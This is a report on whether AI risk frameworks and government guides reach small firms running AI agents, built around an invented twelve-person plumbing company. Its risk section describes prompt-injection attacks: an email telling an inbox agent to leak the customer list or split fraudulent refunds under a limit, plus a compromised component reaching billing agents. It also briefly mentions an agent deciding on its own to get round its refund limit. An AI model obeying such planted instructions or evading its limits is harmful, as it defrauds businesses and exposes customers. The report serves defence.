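# Whether AI risk management frameworks reach the small businesses that deploy AI agents

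## AI agents, small businesses and what it means for guidance to reach them

An AI risk management framework is a published, general method for identifying and limiting the harm an AI system could do. Two widely known examples are the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for voluntary use, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard against which an auditor can certify an organisation. AI companies also offer customers guidance on building and running their products safely.

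Small businesses can now buy AI software that answers customers and books appointments for less than the price of a phone line. It is unclear whether any AI risk management guidance reaches these businesses. If it doesn't, the software will go unsupervised unless someone else oversees it.

### What an AI agent is

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the chatbots of a couple of years earlier as "simple question-and-answer machines". If a plumber asks such a chatbot for a reply to an angry customer, it only produces text. The plumber has to send the reply, so the way the tool works gives them a chance to read the text and change or discard it first.

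An AI agent removes that check. It is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as sending email or issuing refunds, without a person approving each step. When a new email arrives, for example, the software passes it to the model with the owner's standing instructions and any customer records that seem relevant. The model's output can then include a command, such as booking Tuesday at nine or refunding $40, as well as a reply. The software executes the command, returns the result to the model, and repeats the process until the task is finished. A mistake that would have taken a minute to fix in a draft can therefore send a van to the wrong house.

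People who study AI agents define them differently. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is much stricter. Each of the 30 products it documents had to plan towards a broad goal, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and handle general tasks. The Index excludes agents made for a single trade or profession. An automated receptionist for plumbers is therefore an agent under Anthropic's definition but falls outside the Index, so a figure for "agents" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

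An agent's settings matter as much as its definition. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, in which a person approves every step, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or just observes and perhaps audits afterwards. The same product can operate at any of these levels, depending on the settings the owner chose when installing it.

### How a small firm comes to run one

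The easiest way for a small business to deploy an agent is to switch one on inside software it already pays for. Jobber sells scheduling and customer-management software to home-service businesses such as cleaners, landscapers and plumbers. In August 2025 it launched Receptionist, an add-on that answers their calls and texts (Plumbing & Mechanical, *Jobber launches AI-Powered Receptionist*, 2025). It costs $29 a month for 30 conversations and $0.79 for each one after that. Setup takes six steps, including a test call and choosing what Receptionist may do automatically and what it must ask about first. It can then book, cancel and reschedule jobs. Contractor (2026), a trade magazine, reported in October that Yelp had also added tools that reply to enquiries and let customers schedule with tradespeople directly.

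A firm can also buy an agent as a separate product. For example, SkipCalls sells an AI receptionist that connects to Jobber and logs each call there.

Building an agent takes more effort, though less than it used to. Zapier, HubSpot and Microsoft's Copilot Studio all offer no-code builders, in which the user draws a workflow on a screen and fills in templates. A firm with a programmer can write its own software using a model's API, the interface through which one program calls another. A technically confident owner can also host the agent software. Staufer and colleagues record, for example, that n8n, a German company, publishes the code of its agent framework openly. Even then, the model usually comes from another company, since almost all the agents in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

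These routes differ in who decides what the agent can do. Jobber drew up the list of things Receptionist can do, and the owner chooses from it. In a no-code builder, the owner decides what to connect, and connecting everything is often the quickest option. *AI Agent Security Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) describes an agent meant to track marketing campaigns that is given access to a customer database containing contracts and billing details. Corbeels is retelling an analysis by Kiteworks, a vendor, so the example shows how the mistake happens but is not evidence of how often it does.

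An invented plumbing company has twelve people: the owner, an office manager and ten plumbers. Its agent answers calls, texts and emails, books jobs, sends invoices and issues refunds of up to $100 without asking anyone. The owner turned on answering and booking in the company's scheduling software. Jobber's list of actions for Receptionist doesn't include refunds, and neither does this software's, so the company's outside IT firm used a no-code tool to connect the agent to the accounting and payment accounts. Nobody at the company has law, security or compliance in their job title.

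This is a small enterprise under the European Commission's *SME definition*, which classes firms with fewer than 10 staff as micro, fewer than 50 as small and fewer than 250 as medium-sized. A firm must also keep either its turnover or its balance sheet total under a ceiling. The turnover ceilings for the three classes are €2 million, €10 million and €50 million. A firm that belongs to a larger group may have to count the group's figures as well. In this report, a small operator is any business with fewer than 250 employees that runs an AI agent in its own work.

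The label "SME" covers everything from a sole trader to a manufacturer with 240 staff and its own IT department, and surveys define it differently. Proietti and Magnani (2025) point out in *Assessing AI Adoption and Digitalization in SMEs* that many countries outside the EU use significantly different definitions. Their own sample of 36 Italian SMEs consists almost entirely of firms with a turnover below 3 million, so it mainly represents the smaller end of the range. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* compares two Australian surveys, which put AI use among smaller firms at 43% and about two thirds, and warns that they asked different groups different questions.

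### Who can see the agent, and who can change it

Several parties stand between the model and the customer with the leaking tap. A developer trains the model, and a vendor builds a product on it and sells it. A reseller may pass the product on, as in SkipCalls' partner programme, or a managed service provider (MSP) may install it. An MSP is an outside company that runs a small firm's computers, software and security for a fee. The deployer, here the plumbing company, uses the product. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it sells an agent built on its own model.

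The developer has a lot of control over how an agent behaves but can see little of how it is used. Anthropic can retrain a model to stop and ask when a request is unclear, and every business that uses the model gets the change. But when its researchers studied close to a million actions by customers' agents, they had to examine each action separately, with no reliable way to group requests into sessions. They couldn't tell whether a financial trade had gone through or whether a person later reviewed the agent's work. At the plumbing company, the developer might see a command to refund $90 without knowing whether the customer was owed that amount or that the office manager reviews refunds on Fridays.

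Vendors see more of how an agent works than the businesses that deploy it, but not everything. Staufer and colleagues examined HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents. HubSpot supplies the templates, selects the model automatically and requires approval for actions unless the user changes that setting. The business user can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, but writes the instructions and decides what triggers the agent, which can then run in the background without approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will find for these agents.

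What a managed service provider (MSP) can do depends on its contract. It typically holds the administrator passwords, so it could cut the agent's permissions in minutes. But a firm that pays its MSP to keep laptops working may not have paid it to review what the agent tells customers.

The deployer has the best view of the conversations. According to Jobber's *Never miss a customer call with Receptionist*, the owner gets a summary, transcript and recording of each call and can take over a live text conversation. The owner can also rewrite the greeting, remove actions, and choose phrases such as "burst pipe" that send the caller to a person. However, only administrators can open the dashboard, and in a company of twelve that probably means two busy people.

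The customer sees one conversation and can't change anything except by asking for a human or complaining. They may not know that they are talking to an AI, so they may not think to complain. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for disclosing that the agent is an AI in 21 of the 30 products they studied, and business platforms generally leave disclosure to the deployer. Jobber encourages its users to tell callers that an AI is answering but doesn't require it. It also recommends simulated call-centre background noise so that callers know the line is still live during pauses.

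Official guidance reflects this division of labour. IMDA warned in January 2026 that the number of parties involved spreads accountability thin, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later version that separates the duties of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers. Six agencies from five countries released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). They addressed the advice on design mainly to developers, on development to developers and vendors, and on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. A plumbing company is an operator in this sense, and must first work out which parts of the document apply to it.

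### What could go wrong, and who would notice first

If the agent misreads a complaint and refunds $80 that the company didn't owe, the customer has little reason to report it. The error goes unnoticed until the office manager reconciles the accounts, and an amount that small may be missed even then. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer knows at once. The company therefore hears about mistakes that hurt customers sooner than those that cost it money, and the owner can't conclude much about mistaken payments from a month without complaints.

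If an agent wrongly tells a caller that the warranty covers a repair, the business finds out only when the customer disputes the invoice. The false statement is in the transcript, but nobody reads the transcript of a call that ended well. The first employee to learn of the dispute is likely to be a plumber at the customer's home.

A business may never find out that its agent has leaked customer data. Jobber lets a firm set Receptionist to recognise a known phone number, greet the caller by name and mention the date and time of the next appointment. But people can fake caller ID. If the plumbing company uses a similar setting, a stranger who fakes a customer's number could learn when that household expects a tradesman, and the log would show a routine call from an existing client. IMDA's list of harms includes this sort of failure, in which an agent gives away sensitive details without any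 break-in because it failed to treat them as sensitive.

The malicious email is the least familiar of these risks. An agent that reads the inbox passes strangers' words to the model alongside the owner's instructions, and the model can treat a stranger's text as the owner's instructions. Security people call this prompt injection. The six agencies describe a phishing email with hidden instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An attacker targeting the plumbing company might instead send an email that looks like a complaint but tells the agent to send out the customer list, or to make twenty $95 refunds to a new card, each below the $100 limit.

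The agencies also describe an attack that starts with a third-party component. An organisation runs an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and adds a scheduling component without checking what it can access. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the system granted at start-up and never checked again, and gains access to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, but the plumbing company also has scheduling, refunds and a connection that somebody set up once. In another of the agencies' scenarios, the attacker acts under the agent's own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation detects the attack late. A small firm might first hear of such an attack from its bank, or from customers who have started getting convincing fake invoices.

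### Four steps from a published framework to lower risk

A framework could help with most of this. An owner who followed one might cap the refunds per day as well as per customer, or keep the inbox agent away from the payment account. But "the guidance reached the firm" can mean four quite different things:

1. The firm knows that the framework exists.
2. The firm says that it follows the framework.
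3. The firm carries out the practices in it.
4. The firm's risk is lower as a result.

Researchers find the early steps far easier to measure than the late ones. A survey can establish whether the owner has heard of the NIST AI RMF, but the owner may know only the name. For the second step, researchers rely on the firm's own claim to follow a framework, and firms have reasons to make that claim. If a large property manager sends the plumbing company a form asking whether it follows a recognised AI framework, ticking "yes" takes a second and may win the contract.

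Much larger companies show the same gap between citing a framework and producing results. The developers of half of the 30 agents in the Index cite an AI safety framework, yet Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30. That includes at least ten of the 15 agents whose developers cite a framework. These developers may have tested in private, but an outsider can't tell from the citation that they did.

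Practices also weaken over time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user turns that off. Anthropic found that newer users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they weren't simply careless. They also mostly do software work, where a bad result tends to be noticeable when the program runs. Still, a researcher who visited a business in its first week of using the agent would record different practices from one who visited a year later, even under the same stated policy.

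Even a practice that a firm follows consistently may not lower its risk. The office manager could keep approving every refund by hand but stop reading them after the first two hundred were correct. An auditor who checked only that an approval step existed would still pass the plumbing company. IMDA's framework treats the manager's lapse as automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has been right before, and the updated version suggests tracking how often and how quickly human reviewers overrule the agent.

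The fourth step can also happen without the other three. If the payment account the agent uses had a low daily cap on refunds by default, the cap would stop the twenty fraudulent $95 payments at the second or third, even if nobody at the company had heard of NIST.

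## What the frameworks and guides ask a small firm to do

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to produce an AI risk framework, and NIST spent 18 months developing the framework. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is free, and NIST offers it to "organizations of all sizes and in all sectors".

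Only one sentence of the main text is specifically about small and medium-sized organisations. NIST writes that they "may face different challenges than large organizations", depending on their capabilities and resources. It doesn't describe those challenges or suggest what a smaller firm might leave out.

NIST describes who does what in an appendix, which gives a better idea of the reader it had in mind. For operating and monitoring an AI system, it lists system operators, domain experts, AI designers, product developers, evaluators, auditors, compliance experts, managers and researchers. Senior leadership and the board of directors are responsible for governance. NIST also says that, ideally, the people who verify and validate a system aren't the ones who test it. At the plumbing company, the owner and the office manager would have to fill all of these roles between them.

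### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The core of NIST's framework is a list of 72 outcomes grouped under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each outcome describes a result, such as having a way to keep an inventory of AI systems, and the firm has to work out how to achieve it.

Govern's 19 outcomes cover the organisation itself. To meet them, a firm works out which laws apply, decides who is responsible for the AI, trains its staff, lists the systems it uses, and plans for retiring them or for a supplier's failure. The plumbing company could fit much of this on one sheet of paper: the owner is responsible for the agent, the office manager checks its refunds, and calls go to the office if the scheduling software goes down.

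Map has 18 outcomes and covers a particular system and the setting in which it is used. The firm writes down what the system is for, whom it could hurt, what losses its errors would cause and how people will oversee it. NIST intends this work to end in a decision on whether to go ahead with the system at all. This step could be the most useful part of the exercise for the plumbing company. If customers ask for only a few refunds a month, an owner who compared the minutes saved with the risk of twenty fraudulent payments might well leave refunds with the office manager.

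Measure has 22 outcomes and is the longest and most technical function. The firm tests the system before deploying it and regularly afterwards, and evaluates its safety, security, privacy, fairness, explainability and environmental impact. Manage has 13 outcomes for acting on the results. The firm ranks its risks, decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, makes someone responsible for switching the system off, and tells the people affected when it goes wrong.

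About half of the 72 outcomes call for the firm to document something, including 15 of the 18 under Map. A written record lets the legal team in a company of five thousand see what the engineers decided, but in a company of twelve, the person who would read the record usually wrote it or works in the same room as the person who did.

NIST says its actions aren't a checklist and that a firm may pick the outcomes that suit its resources. This freedom helps most when a firm already knows which outcomes matter. Otherwise, the owner has to read all 72 outcomes to find the few worth pursuing.

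NIST's supporting documents add detail, but also more to read. The Playbook, an online companion, suggests actions for reaching the framework's outcomes, and users again choose among them. NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or setting. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers the kind of model that an agent runs on. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), it identifies 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and proposes more than 200 actions under the same four functions. A profile for a small business with a customer-service agent would fit the format, but NIST's latest plan, announced in April 2026, is for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

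In 2023, NIST left the evaluation of its framework's effectiveness to future work and did not promise that a firm that did all of this would be safer. It also warned that using the framework won't by itself give an organisation the accountability or incentives that managing risk depends on.

### What the plumbing company could carry out

An owner working alone could achieve some of the outcomes in an afternoon, but others require staff, data or access to the model that a twelve-person company doesn't have. The table lists nine outcomes from across the four functions.

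| Outcome in the NIST framework | What the company could do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems (Govern) | List the answering add-on and the refund workflow, and who set up each | Nothing |
| Clear roles (Govern) | Name the owner as accountable and the office manager as reviewer | Nothing |
| Human oversight (Map) | Decide which actions need a person's approval | Nothing |
| Risks of third-party components (Map) | List the accounts that the no-code tool can reach | The vendor's information about the model and its data |
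| Assessment by someone who didn't build the system (Measure) | Ask an outsider to try to trick the agent | Staff: the IT firm is the obvious choice, but it built the refund connection |
| Fairness (Measure) | Read a sample of transcripts | Data: too few disputed refunds to show a pattern |
| Explaining and validating the model (Measure) | Make test calls and check the answers | Access to the model |
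| Environmental impact of training (Measure) | Very little | Data that only the developer has |
| A way to shut the system down (Manage) | Write down who can cut its access, including on a Sunday | Perhaps the administrator password, if the IT firm holds it |

The jobs that the company can do without help or special training are directly relevant to the twenty fraudulent refunds. If the owner listed the agent's connections, they would notice that one tool reads strangers' emails and also has access to the payment account. Writing down how to shut the agent off would show them whether anyone at the company can do it without calling the IT firm.

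Most of what the company can't do falls under Measure. The office manager can make thirty test calls and learn something about how the agent handles an angry customer. But even if they all go well, she won't know how the underlying model will respond to a cleverly worded email, or whether the agent will behave the same way after the vendor switches to a newer model next month.

NIST notes that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and that a deployer may not realise its use carries risks the developer didn't foresee. It says every party should manage the risk in whatever it develops, deploys or uses. That principle is reasonable, but a plumbing company has little means of making a model developer answer its questions.

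### A revision in progress, and new work on agents

The framework came out two months after ChatGPT, before small firms could buy agents off the shelf, and the 2023 version is still current. NIST has posted a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023) that a revision is in progress. The notice also cites an instruction in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change.

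These cuts would affect a few of the 72 outcomes. For example, one of the Govern categories is about workforce diversity, and a Map outcome calls for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context. A firm with two people in the office can do little about either. The instruction gives NIST no reason to change the tasks that require a compliance team or access to the model, because they are unrelated to the subjects on the White House's list.

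NIST has also been working on agents outside the framework. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a NIST series in August 2026 on agent identity, which concerns how to establish which agent is acting and what it may do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. The plumbing company has this problem too. If its refund agent logs in with the office manager's password, no one can tell from the payment records which of them sent the money. But Fisher presents the series as a response to enterprises that are rapidly deploying agents, and the plumbing company would buy an identity management system as part of a product rather than design one.

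*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published the same month by NIST, NSA and CISA, has an even narrower audience. The agencies wrote its ten practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Their definition of a control incident excludes anything an agent does at an attacker's direction. An agent that decided on its own to get round its refund limit could therefore count, but one that paid out because of hidden instructions in an email would not, even though a plumber is more likely to face the second problem.

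On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks of that sort, with comments open until 18 December. The report classifies attacks on agentic systems and the defences against them, and NIST intends it to supply a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. A small firm can't do much with the vocabulary, but it might eventually benefit from the guides.

NIST has also not settled who should do what when an agent fails. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as remaining work. A small firm that deploys an agent, such as a plumbing company, would want to know its responsibilities if the agent failed.

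The "SI" in these titles is new. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) now uses the new term, but the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its old name there. An owner who wants federal advice on a $29-a-month AI receptionist may now have to look under "super intelligence".

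### ISO/IEC 42001 and its audit

A firm can follow the NIST framework loosely and privately, but to earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published in December 2023, it has to meet requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which it runs its AI. Dhiman stresses that the standard governs the organisation's processes and leaves the definition of high risk to context, contract or law. A certificate is therefore evidence of how a firm manages its AI, and only indirectly of whether its agent will, for example, send the right refund.

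The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same plan as ISO's standards for quality and information security. A firm works through them roughly in this order:

- **Context (clause 4):** decide which AI systems and parts of the business the management system covers.
- **Leadership (5):** adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- **Planning (6):** assess the risks, decide how to treat them, and assess the effects on people.
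- **Support (7):** provide the money, skills and documents.
- **Operation (8):** carry out the plans.
- **Performance evaluation (9):** monitor the results, hold internal audits and have top management review the system.
- **Improvement (10):** correct what went wrong, then go round again.

Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives, ranging from having an AI policy to managing data and dealing with suppliers. The firm compares its risk treatment with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which records which controls it needs, which it leaves out, and why. The standard can be less work for a small firm than its length suggests. Dhiman notes that it distinguishes the roles an organisation can have, including AI producer, provider and customer. The plumbing company is a customer and trains no model, so it could leave out many of the controls on building one, provided it wrote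 down a reason each time.

Certification begins with an audit in two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the firm's documents and judges whether the firm is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews people and inspects records to see whether the firm does what its documents describe. The certificate typically lasts three years before the firm has to renew it, with a surveillance audit every year in between.

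Certification bodies charge for their auditors' time, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the workforce, because auditors have to check every clause even in a firm of twelve. The work inside the company probably matters more than the fee. An internal auditor has to be impartial, so the office manager can't audit the refunds she approves. A plumber could do it after some training, but he would miss jobs. Otherwise the company would pay a consultant to prepare it for the certification body's audit. In the management review, the owner would be reviewing their own decisions.

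The surveillance audit would benefit customers most, because it could catch an office manager who has stopped reading the refunds she approves, if the auditor looks at how she reviews them.

Advice on combining the frameworks is also written for large organisations. Dhiman proposes a single library of controls that serves ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act, so that organisations don't have to run a separate programme for each. The proposal is for large organisations that run on cloud services and have centralised security and compliance functions. It is a sensible way to avoid duplicated work, but the plumbing company hasn't started on any of the three.

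### Shorter guides

*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 52 guidance documents and condensed their 7,741 recommendations into 258. Crichton and colleagues then used more than 1,200 further sources to explain how an organisation could act on the 258, at which stage and through which of its teams. They acknowledge that the result still offers every organisation the same advice, a problem they have yet to tackle. The 258 recommendations are also still far more than the owner of a small firm will have time to work through.

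The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drew on existing frameworks to try to write something shorter, AI Management Essentials. This self-assessment questionnaire is for businesses of any size that develop, provide or use AI. DSIT published a draft for comment in November 2024, and its *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) reports on the 65 responses.

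Most respondents liked it, finding the structure sensible and the questions useful for identifying gaps. They disagreed about whether it was too demanding for small firms and start-ups. Some found it straightforward, while others pointed out that such firms often lack the time, money and people for AI governance. Several said that certain questions implied a disproportionate amount of governance for a small business, which might struggle both to answer them and to put the measures in place.

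One complaint was that firms buying AI as a service often can't see the vendor's internal processes or training data, so they couldn't answer the questions about where the data came from or whether the system was biased, however much effort they made. The plumbing company would get stuck on the same questions in the NIST framework. Simpler wording wouldn't help, because the owner could understand the questions and still have no way to find the answers.

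DSIT had also suggested making the questionnaire compulsory for companies that sell AI to the government. Nearly all respondents agreed that this would encourage good practice. Most also accepted that it could hurt competition, because large suppliers can deal with the form more easily than small ones. Some wanted an audit as well, since firms would be assessing themselves.

In February 2026, fifteen months after the draft appeared, DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool or require suppliers to use it, because the scope was too broad and one questionnaire couldn't serve such different users. It now plans guidance on the basic governance measures for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI. The consultation is limited evidence about small firms in general, because DSIT describes the balance of opinion in phrases such as "the vast majority" and doesn't break down the answers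 by size of business. The respondents are also likely to be unusually interested in AI governance, so if some of them found parts of the draft too hard, a typical small firm would probably have found those parts harder.

In October 2025 Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, released Guidance for AI Adoption, which condenses responsible AI into six practices and has a Foundations version for businesses just starting to use AI. As Dynamic Business describes it, the first practice is to decide who is accountable. The firm should name a senior leader as overall owner, write a short AI policy, and make a particular person answerable for each AI system. It should also keep a register of those systems, including AI built into other software.

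That last detail matters at the plumbing company because the answering agent came as an option in the scheduling software, and perhaps nobody there thinks of it as a separate AI system. The centre also asks the firm to establish what the vendor, the developer and the integrator are each responsible for, so that the owner knows who to call when something breaks.

The sixth practice is to maintain human control. The amount of oversight should depend on how much the system does alone and how much is at stake, such as automated monitoring for minor tasks and compulsory human review for serious decisions. Someone must be able to pause the system, override it or undo its actions, and the business needs a way to carry on without it. The centre gives the low-risk example of a chatbot that answers basic questions in office hours while an employee can watch it. The risk grows if the chatbot takes on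 harder questions and runs all night unsupervised, though answering at night is much of the reason a plumber would buy an AI receptionist.

The plumbing company could follow the accountability and human-control practices without hiring anyone or having access to the model. But the owner still has to judge how much oversight the stakes require, which is hard. The owner has to know that letting an agent both read an inbox and pay refunds is more dangerous than letting it do either alone, and a short guide has little room to explain why.

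*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six agencies' guidance of May 2026, does cover such dangers. It is the only one of these documents specifically about agents, but small businesses aren't its intended readers. Dynamic Business notes that the agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and that parts of it are highly technical. Its core advice is still easy to follow. An organisation should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, such as letting an email assistant write to any inbox. It should start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and add more only after checking how the agent behaves. The people in charge should also decide in advance which actions need human approval, rather than leave that to the agent.

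The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Taken literally, this would rule out the plumbing company's agent, which handles customers' names, home addresses, phone numbers and appointment times, and also issues refunds. The owner could stop the agent from issuing refunds and keep using it for bookings, but would still have to decide whether customers' contact details count as sensitive, a question a bank would give to its security team. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, which published the guidance, separately advises small businesses using AI to keep a person involved in decisions where the stakes are high or the operation is sensitive.

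### Whether the full frameworks ask too much

The complaint that frameworks like NIST's are out of proportion for small firms dates from soon after NIST released its framework. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce said at a conference at the time that small businesses lack the resources and "don't have a legal department to look at this". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported his remark and the panel's view that most larger businesses were already working on the framework. Richards praised the framework but wanted more of the effort to go into smaller companies.

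The complaint is largely that following a framework takes about as much work at a small firm as at a large one. Suppose it takes 80 hours a year. A company of 1,200 people can give the work to a compliance officer with little disruption. At the plumbing company, it takes two weeks of the office manager's time, and the invoices go out late. If large customers or the government then require the framework, as DSIT considered doing, the small firm may lose the contract to a competitor with better paperwork but an agent that is no safer.

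One counterargument is that risk depends on what an agent can do and has little to do with the firm's size. A multinational's agent that only drafts internal memos can do less damage than a plumbing company's agent that reads strangers' emails and sends money. A customer whose address has leaked is no better off because the company is small. NIST also ties effort to risk, suggesting that systems that deal directly with people or involve sensitive personal data may call for higher priority, and that low-risk uses may need less attention. By that standard, the plumbing company's agent should be a high priority.

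The reply is slightly overstated, because size does affect the total harm. If a national chain gave its agent the same powers, the agent would deal with thousands of times as many customers, and a single fault could hurt far more of them. But headcount is a poor measure of exposure. A letting agency with two employees might hold passport scans for 900 tenants, while a building firm with 200 employees might hold little more than invoices. Small firms also have less to fall back on. Losing $1,900 through twenty refunds of $95 would matter more to a firm of twelve than to a chain, which is also more likely to employ someone to catch such losses.

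Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different parts of the frameworks. Much of what NIST and ISO ask for is meant to coordinate large numbers of people, such as documented lines of communication, training programmes, management reviews, and separate teams for building and checking. A firm of twelve needs far less of this, and making it produce the documents anyway would add little safety. But limits on the agent itself are worth as much at a small company as at a large one. These include a daily cap on refunds, separation between the inbox and the payment account, and an off switch that somebody at the firm can reach. They take little effort to set up where the product offers them. A proportionate version for the plumbing company would drop most of the paperwork but keep strict limits on what the agent can do.

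None of the guides bases its advice only on what the agent can do. Australia's comes closest because it ties oversight to the agent's autonomy and the stakes, but it also asks for a policy and a register. DSIT plans to sort the readers of its future guidance by firm size and whether they deploy AI, which doesn't account for what an agent can do. Two twelve-person plumbing companies that both deploy agents would get the same advice even if one agent only booked appointments and the other paid refunds.

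Proportionality is an even weaker guide to the tasks under Measure. It makes sense to excuse a plumbing company from validating a language model, because it has no means of doing so, but the model is still just as likely to misbehave, which was the reason for validating it. Similarly, if DSIT drops the question about a vendor's training data, the form becomes fairer to the plumbing company, but the data are no better examined than before.

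## How many small businesses use AI agents

Nobody has a reliable count of the small firms that run AI agents. Government statisticians in several countries measure how many businesses use AI, but most of them put a plumbing company whose agent can send money in the same category as a bakery that asks ChatGPT to name a cake. Companies that sell to small businesses have asked about agents directly and report much higher figures, but their samples may not represent small firms in general.

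### AI use by size of firm

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses with employees whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to May 2026. The share has kept rising since, to 24.6% in early October and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the results of every round.

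AI use varies little with size among the smallest firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the survey up to 4 October. AI use was 23.3% at firms with one to four employees and 22.1% at firms with 10 to 19, the plumbing company's bracket. Use rises clearly only above 50 employees and reaches 40.7% at firms with 250 or more. Very small firms also seem to have started using AI later. The Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use between December and May at firms with fewer than 20 employees, while larger firms increased their use.

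British figures are higher. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, about three times the share in late 2023. The figure was 28% among firms with fewer than ten employees, and only 13% in construction, the sector that includes plumbers.

DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses, including sole traders, between October 2025 and January 2026. About 86% of them handled digital data, and 41% of that group used AI. The table compares the three surveys.

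| Employees | US, to October 2026, from Willison | UK, June 2026, from ONS | UK firms handling digital data, winter 2025–26, from the *UK Business Data Survey 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 21–23% | 28% | 41% (sole traders 40%) |
| 10 to 49 | 22–24% | 35% across all firms with 10 or more | 51% |
| 50 to 249 | 28–34% | Included in the 35% | 58% |
| 250 or more | 41% | 49% | 82% |

*AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of small and medium-sized firms in Australia used AI between December 2025 and February 2026, down from 45% in the previous quarter. The data come from the National AI Centre's SME AI Pulse, which covers at least 400 firms a month. This gives a quarterly figure a margin of error of about three points, so the fall could be noise. Construction again had one of the lowest rates, at under 30%.

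### Official questions about agents

These surveys contain little about agents. The ONS breaks AI use down into large language models, visual content, two kinds of machine learning, robotics and "other", with no category for agents. The Census Bureau gives virtual customer-service agents as one example of AI use, but firms give a single yes-or-no answer covering all the examples. Saadeldin describes agentic AI as "largely untapped" among Australian small firms, without giving a percentage.

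DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* surveyed 3,500 British firms with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025, and asked specifically about agentic AI. It found that 16% of the firms used AI, and that 7% of those users had agentic AI, including pilots. That is 1.1% of all the firms surveyed.

The figure is less reliable than it appears. In 100 follow-up interviews, few people had heard the term "agentic AI" and very few could explain it. Owners might therefore have failed to count an automated receptionist or wrongly counted a simple chatbot. The interviewers also spoke to the person responsible for technology, who might not have known what colleagues had set up for themselves. The fieldwork ended three months before Jobber launched its Receptionist.

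The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* is more recent but has only a rough proxy for agent use. Among firms that used AI, 5% had tools that "make decisions automatically without human involvement", or about 1.8% of all businesses. This figure can include software that isn't an agent, such as a lender's program that rejects loan applications by itself. It may also miss some agents, because a plumber whose agent books jobs may not think of booking as a decision.

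The same survey also gives a rough upper limit on the share of small businesses using agents, because an agent must be connected to the systems it acts in. Among businesses that used AI, only 27% of those with up to nine employees and 31% of those with 10 to 49 had integrated it into their business systems. That is about 10% of all businesses in the smaller group and 16% in the larger one, once firms that don't use AI or handle digital data are included. Many of these probably had only a writing assistant inside Microsoft Word.

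*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports an OECD survey of small firms in 12 countries, which received 2,018 replies in late 2025 and early 2026. Of these firms, 61% used AI, and 3.6% of the AI users deployed agents, which amounts to 45 firms, or about 2.2% of the sample. They used agents mainly for work with several steps, such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns.

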